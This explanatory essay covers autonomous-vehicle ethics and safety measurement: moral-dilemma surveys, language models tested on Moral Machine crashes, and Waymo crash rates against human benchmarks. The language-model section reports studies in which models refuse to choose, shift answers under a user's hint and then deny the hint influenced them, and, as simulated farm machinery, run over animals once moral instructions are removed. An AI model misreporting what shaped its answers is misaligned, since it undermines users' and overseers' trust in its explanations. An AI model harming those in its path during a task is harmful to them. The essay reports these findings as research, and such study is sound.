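The website also told users exactly who would die. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) instead reports four experiments that involved a risk of injury, in which participants programmed their own car to protect either the driver or five pedestrians. Most protected the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how large they thought the risk was. So an engineer can't infer from the 76% who approved of a passenger's certain death how many would accept a 10% risk to the passenger. Geisslinger's survey, which supplied the weights for the planner described earlier, came closer to what a car needs because it gave participants probabilities.

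Faulhaber and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had participants drive in virtual reality and choose which of two lanes to enter. Participants consistently spared the greater number, even when that meant sacrificing themselves. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of such experiments, describes the method as making scenes feel more real. But participants knew they were in no physical danger, so their self-sacrifice is weak evidence of what they would do in a real car.

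Drivers' reactions might also be a poor guide to what people want from a machine, although *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that in several studies, people wanted human drivers and driverless cars to make similar choices.

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević object to the trolley format as a whole. They propose virtual-reality scenes of everyday traffic that vary the driver's character, the driver's action and its consequences. Answers to such cases would be more useful to engineers, since a planner makes nearly all its decisions in ordinary traffic.

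### The same crashes put to language models

Carmakers are exploring language models as driving aids, so researchers have given the models written descriptions of the Moral Machine's crashes. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) began with four models that are now obsolete. One of them, Google's PaLM 2, often produced the mistaken justification that saving the smaller group would result in fewer deaths.

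*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models. The table compares people's gaps with those of most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family from 2024. A negative number means the models favored the opposite choice.

| Preference | People | GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
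| Young over old | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | Over 0.5 |

Some preferences that were mild in people were strong in the models, notably the preference for sparing pedestrians. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto combined the differences between each model and people on the nine factors into a single distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The closest of the 52 models, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6. Newer versions were not reliably closer.

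A short distance is not proof of good judgement. Suppose a model matched people on everything except that it ignored age, sex, fitness and status, in line with the German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. Its distance would be:

√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.62

A model that followed this ban perfectly would therefore score slightly worse than GPT-4 did.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, applied the same measure to 75 model configurations, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Larger models' choices were closer to people's, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was larger among small models. These results are useful for predicting what Moral Machine users would choose, but they are much weaker evidence that larger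 models make better moral decisions, since those users favoured executives over homeless people.

### Answers that change with the wording

Part of the early results came from the way Takemoto generated the crashes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that in the scenarios that compared group sizes, answering "Case 1" saved the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always gave that answer regardless of the crash would have shown a gap of 0.5 in favour of saving more lives. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated crashes the same way, so the same bias may affect their figures.

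Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then changed only the order, labels, punctuation or phrasing. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the four models they tested this way, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a crash in 12.6% of cases. It fairly consistently chose to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but when the groups differed only in sex, its answer changed 70% of the time.

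Models' choices also vary with the language of the prompt. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on crash dilemmas in 107 languages. On its scale, where 0 means perfect agreement with people and 2.45 is the maximum distance, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish. The same model gave animals more weight in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. The models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers, but a car's choices in a crash still shouldn't depend on its language setting.

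Many models refuse to choose, and Jin and colleagues had to supply the start of the answer to get a usable reply. Oh and Demberg consider refusal a good response in principle. A car can't refuse, because staying in its lane also determines who gets hit.

Newer models are still easy to sway. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and three other models which of two groups to save. A short hint, such as the user's own preference, shifted the choices by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with about one point when the question was repeated unchanged. In nearly a fifth of the clear shifts, the model moved away from the group the hint favoured. When asked about such reversals, the models usually identified the hint but denied that it had affected them.

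Averages can hide this instability. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, judge which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were wrongs such as disloyalty, not crashes. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 sets of comparisons. Yet when they averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking of values, and the four rankings were almost identical. None of them matched the ranking from any single set. Takemoto's distances between models and people also come from averages over thousands of crashes, so they could hide the same problem.

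Recent models agree on the simplest case. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all answered that it is permissible to divert a tram from five people to one, and rated their confidence at five out of five. But agreement on a famous example is poor evidence of how a model would behave when controlling a machine.

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to that situation, although the potential victims are animals. Nine models controlled simulated farm machinery and made 7,201 decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, while the much older GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. When the researchers removed the moral expectations from the instructions, the models almost always ran the animals over. Adding four points to the instructions about how the machine drives raised the rate by 15 to 35 percentage points for models in the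 middle of the ranking.

### From what people prefer to what is better

Even if most people prefer that cars save the young, it doesn't follow that saving the young is the better outcome. Drawing that conclusion requires a reason to treat the preference as authoritative, and those who draw it offer two.

One reason to consult the public is legitimacy. Everyone who uses the roads bears some of the risk, so carmakers and philosophers shouldn't set the rules alone. Awad told MIT News that he hopes public engagement in such decisions will become more common. The argument is good, but a fair vote can still produce a bad rule, such as one that makes cars spare executives before homeless people.

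The other reason to consider public preferences is adoption. Awad and colleagues argue that agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens disliked the result and refused to use the cars. This matters to a consequentialist even if the public is wrong, but only because people might otherwise keep driving themselves. If they would accept the cars anyway, or could be persuaded to, this reason no longer applies.

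Desire theories of well-being hold that people benefit from getting what they want, so if every wish counts, a million people's mild preference for saving an executive could outweigh a homeless man's wish to live. Scanlon's World Cup case raises the same problem of small benefits to many people outweighing a grave harm to one, but in the crash case, the majority's preferences also determine who is harmed.

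The answers are also unstable. People choose differently when they can ask for equal treatment, and their approval of a car depends on whether they are judging it or buying it. A lawmaker who wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which of these answers to follow. A language model's answers can't settle that choice, because the model bears none of the risk and its answers may change when someone relabels the options.

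*How does the method change what we measure?* says that preference studies can show where people's intuitions conflict with regulations and can supply starting values for decision models, but do not provide a blueprint for cars. For instance, the strong preference for sparing children is not a good enough reason to repeal Germany's ban on choosing whom to spare by age, but it does mean that the government will have to explain the ban, preferably before a fatal crash involving a child.

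Surveys are also a good way to choose among options the law already allows, such as how much extra risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist. Researchers would need to recruit a representative sample, describe risks instead of certain deaths, include equal treatment as a possible answer, and check that the results hold when the questions are reworded. A city that already has driverless taxis can learn more about whether people will use them by counting passengers than by running a survey.

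## Measuring a driverless fleet against human drivers

Passenger numbers can show whether people accept driverless taxis. To find out whether the taxis hurt fewer people than human drivers do, a city needs crash records. The calculation itself is short:

crash rate = vehicles in crashes ÷ millions of miles driven

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crash rate ÷ human benchmark)

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures, in its online Safety Impact Data Hub. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

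| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| An airbag firing in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with an injury, and average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The difference of 841 is a net figure, so we can't tell from it whether the people hurt in those 182 crashes would also have been hurt with human drivers.

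### Deciding what counts as a crash

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles. For the first four years, almost any physical contact counted. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if somebody is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would therefore make its taxis look much worse than they are.

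NHTSA moved its crash-reporting threshold closer to the police threshold in June 2025, so the number of reported minor crashes should drop at that point even if the driving stayed the same. Waymo (2025) mentions the change in its data notes.

Waymo deals with the mismatch by comparing only outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the taxi, in another vehicle or on foot. For serious injuries, it also relies on police reports, and if it can't get one in time, it marks the case as unknown. The published rates imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death, so a single missing report could noticeably change the rate.

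Police records often note whether a vehicle needed towing, but towing isn't a comparable measure of crash severity for self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Companies tow their self-driving vehicles whenever the vehicles can't resume driving by themselves, even if only a sensor is damaged. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the self-driving vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The self-driving vehicle was usually standing still when the other hit it, so damage can't explain the difference.

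### Counting crashes and miles

One crash can produce several reports, because a company may update its first report and a contractor that supplies test drivers may file another. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents.

A taxi company records a crash whenever one of its own vehicles is in one, so the human benchmark should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear about 75% worse if an analyst used 1.9 as the benchmark.

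Crash counts are even more misleading without the number of miles driven. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

### Building the human benchmark

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the human benchmark matches the fleet's locations and operating conditions. To build a matching benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with state crash and traffic records, keep only the data for passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis run, and exclude freeways.

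They then adjust for where the taxis drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three, but if taxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the right benchmark is five. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that when one driverless service in San Francisco expanded from early testing to commercial rides, its expected crash rate rose to more than 30% above the county average because it was doing more of its driving in dense areas.

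The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if taxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the benchmark crash rate is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and whether a fleet should have to be safer than sober, attentive drivers is a separate question.

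### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries. Waymo has to report every injury that anyone alleges, so it raises the human rate to compensate:

benchmark = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

The correction raises the rate from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without it, the 82% reduction falls to about 74%, and in some cities the change is much larger.

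| Area | Waymo | Human drivers, corrected | Reduction with correction | Reduction without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |

Some correction is clearly right, since leaving it out means assuming that human drivers report every injury. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that reporting may vary from place to place. Nobody has measured the figure for Los Angeles, where much of the apparent benefit depends on it.

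Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury. People presumably fail to report some of those crashes too, so these two figures are more likely to understate the reduction than to exaggerate it.

### How much could be luck

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles could be partly good luck. The 95% confidence interval for the true average over that distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the average were 8.8, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, so the interval corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%.

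For crashes with any injury, the same method gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. That range spans 6 percentage points, while the corrected and uncorrected figures, 82% and 74%, differ by 8. With this many miles, the choice of correction affects the result more than chance does.

The rise in Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.41 to 0.67 per million miles isn't evidence that its taxis have become less safe. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues based the earlier rate on only three crashes over 7.14 million miles. Three crashes over that distance would be unsurprising at any true rate between 0.09 and 1.23 per million miles.

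The uncertainty in comparing two crash rates comes almost entirely from the smaller sample. The imbalance that Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* criticizes as absurd, 89 Waymo crashes against more than 24 million involving human drivers, therefore doesn't by itself make the comparison unreliable. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the confidence interval.

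### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues removed crashes that people wouldn't normally report from Waymo's side, so they didn't have to add unreported crashes to the human side. They first excluded incidents on private property, incidents that weren't crashes and those with a human driving, which left 736 between July 2021 and December 2024. For each one, they judged from the company's description whether a reasonable person would have called the police if it had involved an ordinary car. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but judged that a crash probably wouldn't have been reported if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

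They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the crashes they reviewed. As a check, they looked at how often the federal record mentioned police involvement. The record mentioned it for 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 16% of the rest, so the three categories were at least in a sensible order.

Only Waymo had published its mileage, so only Waymo's rate could be calculated. Its taxis had 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles:

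| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The Austin result is nearly useless because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with anything from a rate 87% below the human rate to one almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

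For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's 82% even though their method was quite different. They left out seven Waymo crashes with injuries of unknown severity. If they had counted all seven, the reduction would have been about 72%.

### Two answers for San Francisco

Waymo reports that its taxis have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The headline IIHS figure for the same city is 35% fewer crashes, but it includes crashes that only damaged property, which explains much of the gap. Counting only injury crashes in both studies brings the figures much closer.

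| San Francisco measure | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, uncorrected | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, corrected | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for the difference between the last two rows. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, although the taxis mostly stayed within San Francisco during their study. Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its taxis used. Human drivers there have more than three times as many reported injury crashes per mile as in the wider area.

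The two studies also cover different years. The official mileage for the wider area jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in state reporting. Crashes hardly changed, so the higher mileage lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 and made Waymo look worse by comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that such oddities did not affect their overall conclusions. The 35% reduction is still uncertain, because 25 crashes over that distance would fit any reduction from 4% to 58%.

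Waymo's benchmark is better for this purpose because taxis that work in dense streets should be compared with people who drive there. The IIHS figure is still a useful check, because it gives a lower human crash rate and the taxis' crash rate is below even that.

### Taxis with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has someone in it who might get hurt, but a driverless taxi is often empty because it also drives between passengers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

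Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people to injure, not from better driving. Jang estimates how much this matters by looking at how often a crash injures someone, among crashes severe enough to involve at least a moderate injury, a tow or an airbag:

| Vehicle | Crashes that injured someone |
|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
| Driverless, occupied | 44% |
| All driverless | 28% |
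| Human-driven | 66% |

The gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles is about 38 percentage points overall, but only 22 when the driverless vehicle is occupied. Empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. Better driving doesn't explain all of the remaining 22 points either, because Jang's finding about tows means that some of the driverless crashes were probably minor.

Jang measured how severe crashes are once they happen, while Waymo measures how often injury crashes happen per mile, so Jang's 42% can't be applied directly to Waymo's 82%. But an outcome that doesn't depend on passengers is a better measure of how well the taxis drive. Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag firing in any vehicle are also down by 82%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%. The airbag figure is probably the best single number on the hub,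 since it doesn't depend on the 32% correction either.

### Crash types and insurance claims

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered the first 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

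The pattern has continued. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this kind, against 404 expected from human drivers. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Most of these are probably other drivers hitting the taxi, judging by Teoh and colleagues' cases, in which the taxi was in front in 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes and behind in 2.

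Insurance claims avoid police reports altogether. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared how often other people claimed against the taxis and against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, claims for property damage were 76% lower and there were no injury claims at all. A second study covered 25.3 million miles:

| Compared with | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
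| All human-driven cars | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% lower | 90% lower |

Liability claims track blame more closely than crash counts do, since people usually claim against the driver they think was responsible. The second row also shows that the result doesn't depend on comparing new taxis with old cars that lack modern safety features.

### Why deaths are harder to measure

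In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, which Scanlon and colleagues give as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over 250 million miles. The probability of driving a given distance without any deaths is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rate × miles)

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would average 3 deaths over 250 million miles, and the chance of it having none is e^(−3), or about 5%. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. But even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none.

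Waymo's vehicles have now driven more than 250 million miles and may have been involved in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on self-driving vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. For later months, Waymo doesn't list deaths separately but includes them in its figure for serious injury or worse, so its five areas can have had at most three fatal crashes by June 2026, unless police reports are missing.

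At least one fatal crash involving a Waymo has since happened elsewhere. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in August, in which another car threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method would count such a crash against the taxi, just as it would against a human driver in the same position.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city taxis. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the surface streets of Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A higher human rate makes a difference easier to detect, and each fatal crash makes it harder:

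| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

At the local rate, 271.3 million miles would be enough if the fleet had one fatal crash but slightly too few if it had two. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and will publish one when it does.

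In the meantime, simulations offer some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a test built from human crashes can't reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

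### Companies that do not publish their miles

The results above don't apply to driverless cars in general. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and in December 2025 Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company, Waymo, that had released enough data to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS study found 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without enough mileage data, nobody can tell whether either number is high. A company with good results has more reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's record is probably a poor guide to its competitors' records.

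Jang tried to include the other companies by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Self-driving vehicles were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

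That last comparison assumes that being hit from behind depends only on how much a vehicle drives. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that any type of crash can stand in for mileage, because a self-driving system controls everything the vehicle does. A taxi that brakes abruptly might be hit from behind more often, which would make its ratio look better. Even if Jang's assumption holds, a company's mix of crashes could look reassuring when the total number is far too high.

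### Company data and changing software

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies of its safety. The IIHS study is independent, but it also relies on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions. To fabricate the entire 82% reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold or hide over 800 injury crashes.

Subtler bias in the companies' descriptions is more plausible. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only 7 that way. Although Jang had instructed it to rely on the points of contact, its classifications still tended to follow the company's account. People reading the same descriptions could make the same mistake. Some descriptions also leave out important facts. Among crashes with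 a recorded injury, 7.5% looked too minor to report because the text never mentioned the injury.

Crash reports can omit serious details. In 2023, a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over its incomplete reports of the crash.

The software also changes as the miles accumulate, and cumulative figures are slow to reflect any resulting change in safety. At about 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% for serious-injury crashes, 82% for airbag deployments and 82% for crashes with any injury. The figures three months later were almost identical. But if the injury rate had doubled over the latest 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo could now usefully publish separate results for its most recent driving, since those 51 million miles are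 nearly as many as the whole peer-reviewed study covered.

Researchers have agreed on a checklist of good practices for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It calls for matching crash definitions, roads and places, using the same units on both sides, and being open about data and methods. Waymo employees helped write it, as did Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, and an international standard based partly on it is in preparation. But the checklist can't make a company publish its mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, and to label each crash by type and severity so that researchers no longer have to read hundreds of descriptions.

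Scanlon and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish their benchmarks early and choose the study period before they analyse the data. With five areas, several kinds of injury and 11 types of crash, a company that chose which comparisons to report after seeing the results could almost always find a flattering one.

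## Choosing the safety standard, and the effects that crash rates omit

A crash rate shows how a fleet compares with a group of drivers, but somebody has to choose the group. In a hypothetical city, drunk, tired or distracted people drive a tenth of the miles and have 22 injury crashes per million miles. Everyone else has 2, so the average is 4. A fleet with 3 would have 25% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver, but 50% more than an attentive one.

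The fleet's effect on the city also depends on who stops driving. Every million miles that customers switch to the fleet prevents 19 injury crashes if they used to drive home drunk, but adds one if they were attentive drivers.

Regulators and engineers have proposed several standards:

| Standard | What a fleet has to show |
|---|---|
| Average driver | It crashes less often per mile than human drivers as a whole |
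| Attentive driver | It reacts at least as well as a sober driver who never looks away |
| Careful and competent driver | It also anticipates danger, for example by slowing down near a school |
| Positive balance of risks | Total harm is lower with the fleet than without it |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Its operator has taken every precaution whose cost is not out of proportion to the benefit |

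The last standard comes from British safety law and involves no comparison with human drivers. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers could still fail it if the operator had left out a cheap precaution. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) points out that an operator could meet the standard by cutting every risk by a similar amount, or by putting most of its effort into the largest one, such as the risk to pedestrians.

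### The British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these standards. It requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had suggested three options for the safety standard: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in a crash, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

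The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft of the principles. It sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the planned international rules would delay the vehicles and their benefits. The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

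None of the principles contains a target crash rate. The government has to authorise a vehicle before it has driven enough miles in Britain for its crash rate to be statistically meaningful, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Assessors would instead judge how the vehicle drives, much as a driving examiner does. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner.

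Assessors can judge behaviour before anyone is hurt. But the department assumes that vehicles that behave well will crash less, and it can check this only later, through the annual reports the Act requires.

The draft is stricter about evidence than most published crash studies. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would not qualify even if the taxis had driven in London, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

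The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework should be ready by late 2027. When the consultation opened, Britain had not yet listed any vehicle as automated (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes the crash. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried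 across the road in front of it, from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the 14 mph impact would have had more than five times the energy.

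Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a child running out from between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off time, so a careful driver would have slowed down before seeing her. Waymo's model covers only what happens once the child is visible, so it tests how the driver reacts but not whether the driver had already slowed down as a precaution.

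Based on Waymo's figures, a little more caution might have prevented the collision. For equally hard braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph gives 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph gives 15² = 225, so a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the point of impact.

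The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* says the taxi was probably breaking the lower limit moments before the crash. That doesn't follow from the NTSB's findings, since a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently.

The NTSB's preliminary findings, from March 2026, do not determine the probable cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026), which is much closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's.

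The standards give different verdicts on the same few seconds:

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Average driver | Acceptable if such crashes are rare enough |
| Attentive driver | A success, at under 6 mph against 14 mph |
| Careful and competent driver | A failure if a careful driver would have approached more slowly |
| Positive balance of risks | Acceptable if the fleet prevents more harm elsewhere |
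| As low as reasonably practicable | Probably a failure, because slowing down was cheap |

Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 mph for another 200 metres would have taken about three and a half seconds.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) sympathises with Koopman's standard but warns that it could be unfair in practice. Two good drivers may choose different speeds on the same street, and after any crash, somebody can say the car should have gone more slowly. If companies expected to be blamed for every crash, they might keep their cars off busy streets.

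This worry hardly applies in Santa Monica, where the danger was obvious before the girl appeared. Changing Lanes proposes fixed rules for places like school zones. For crashes elsewhere, it proposes full disclosure without presuming that the car was at fault. That seems a good compromise, because engineers can program a speed limit for drop-off time much more easily than a general instruction to be reasonable.

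### The case for deploying early

A stricter standard takes longer to meet, and human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how waiting would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that allows driverless cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

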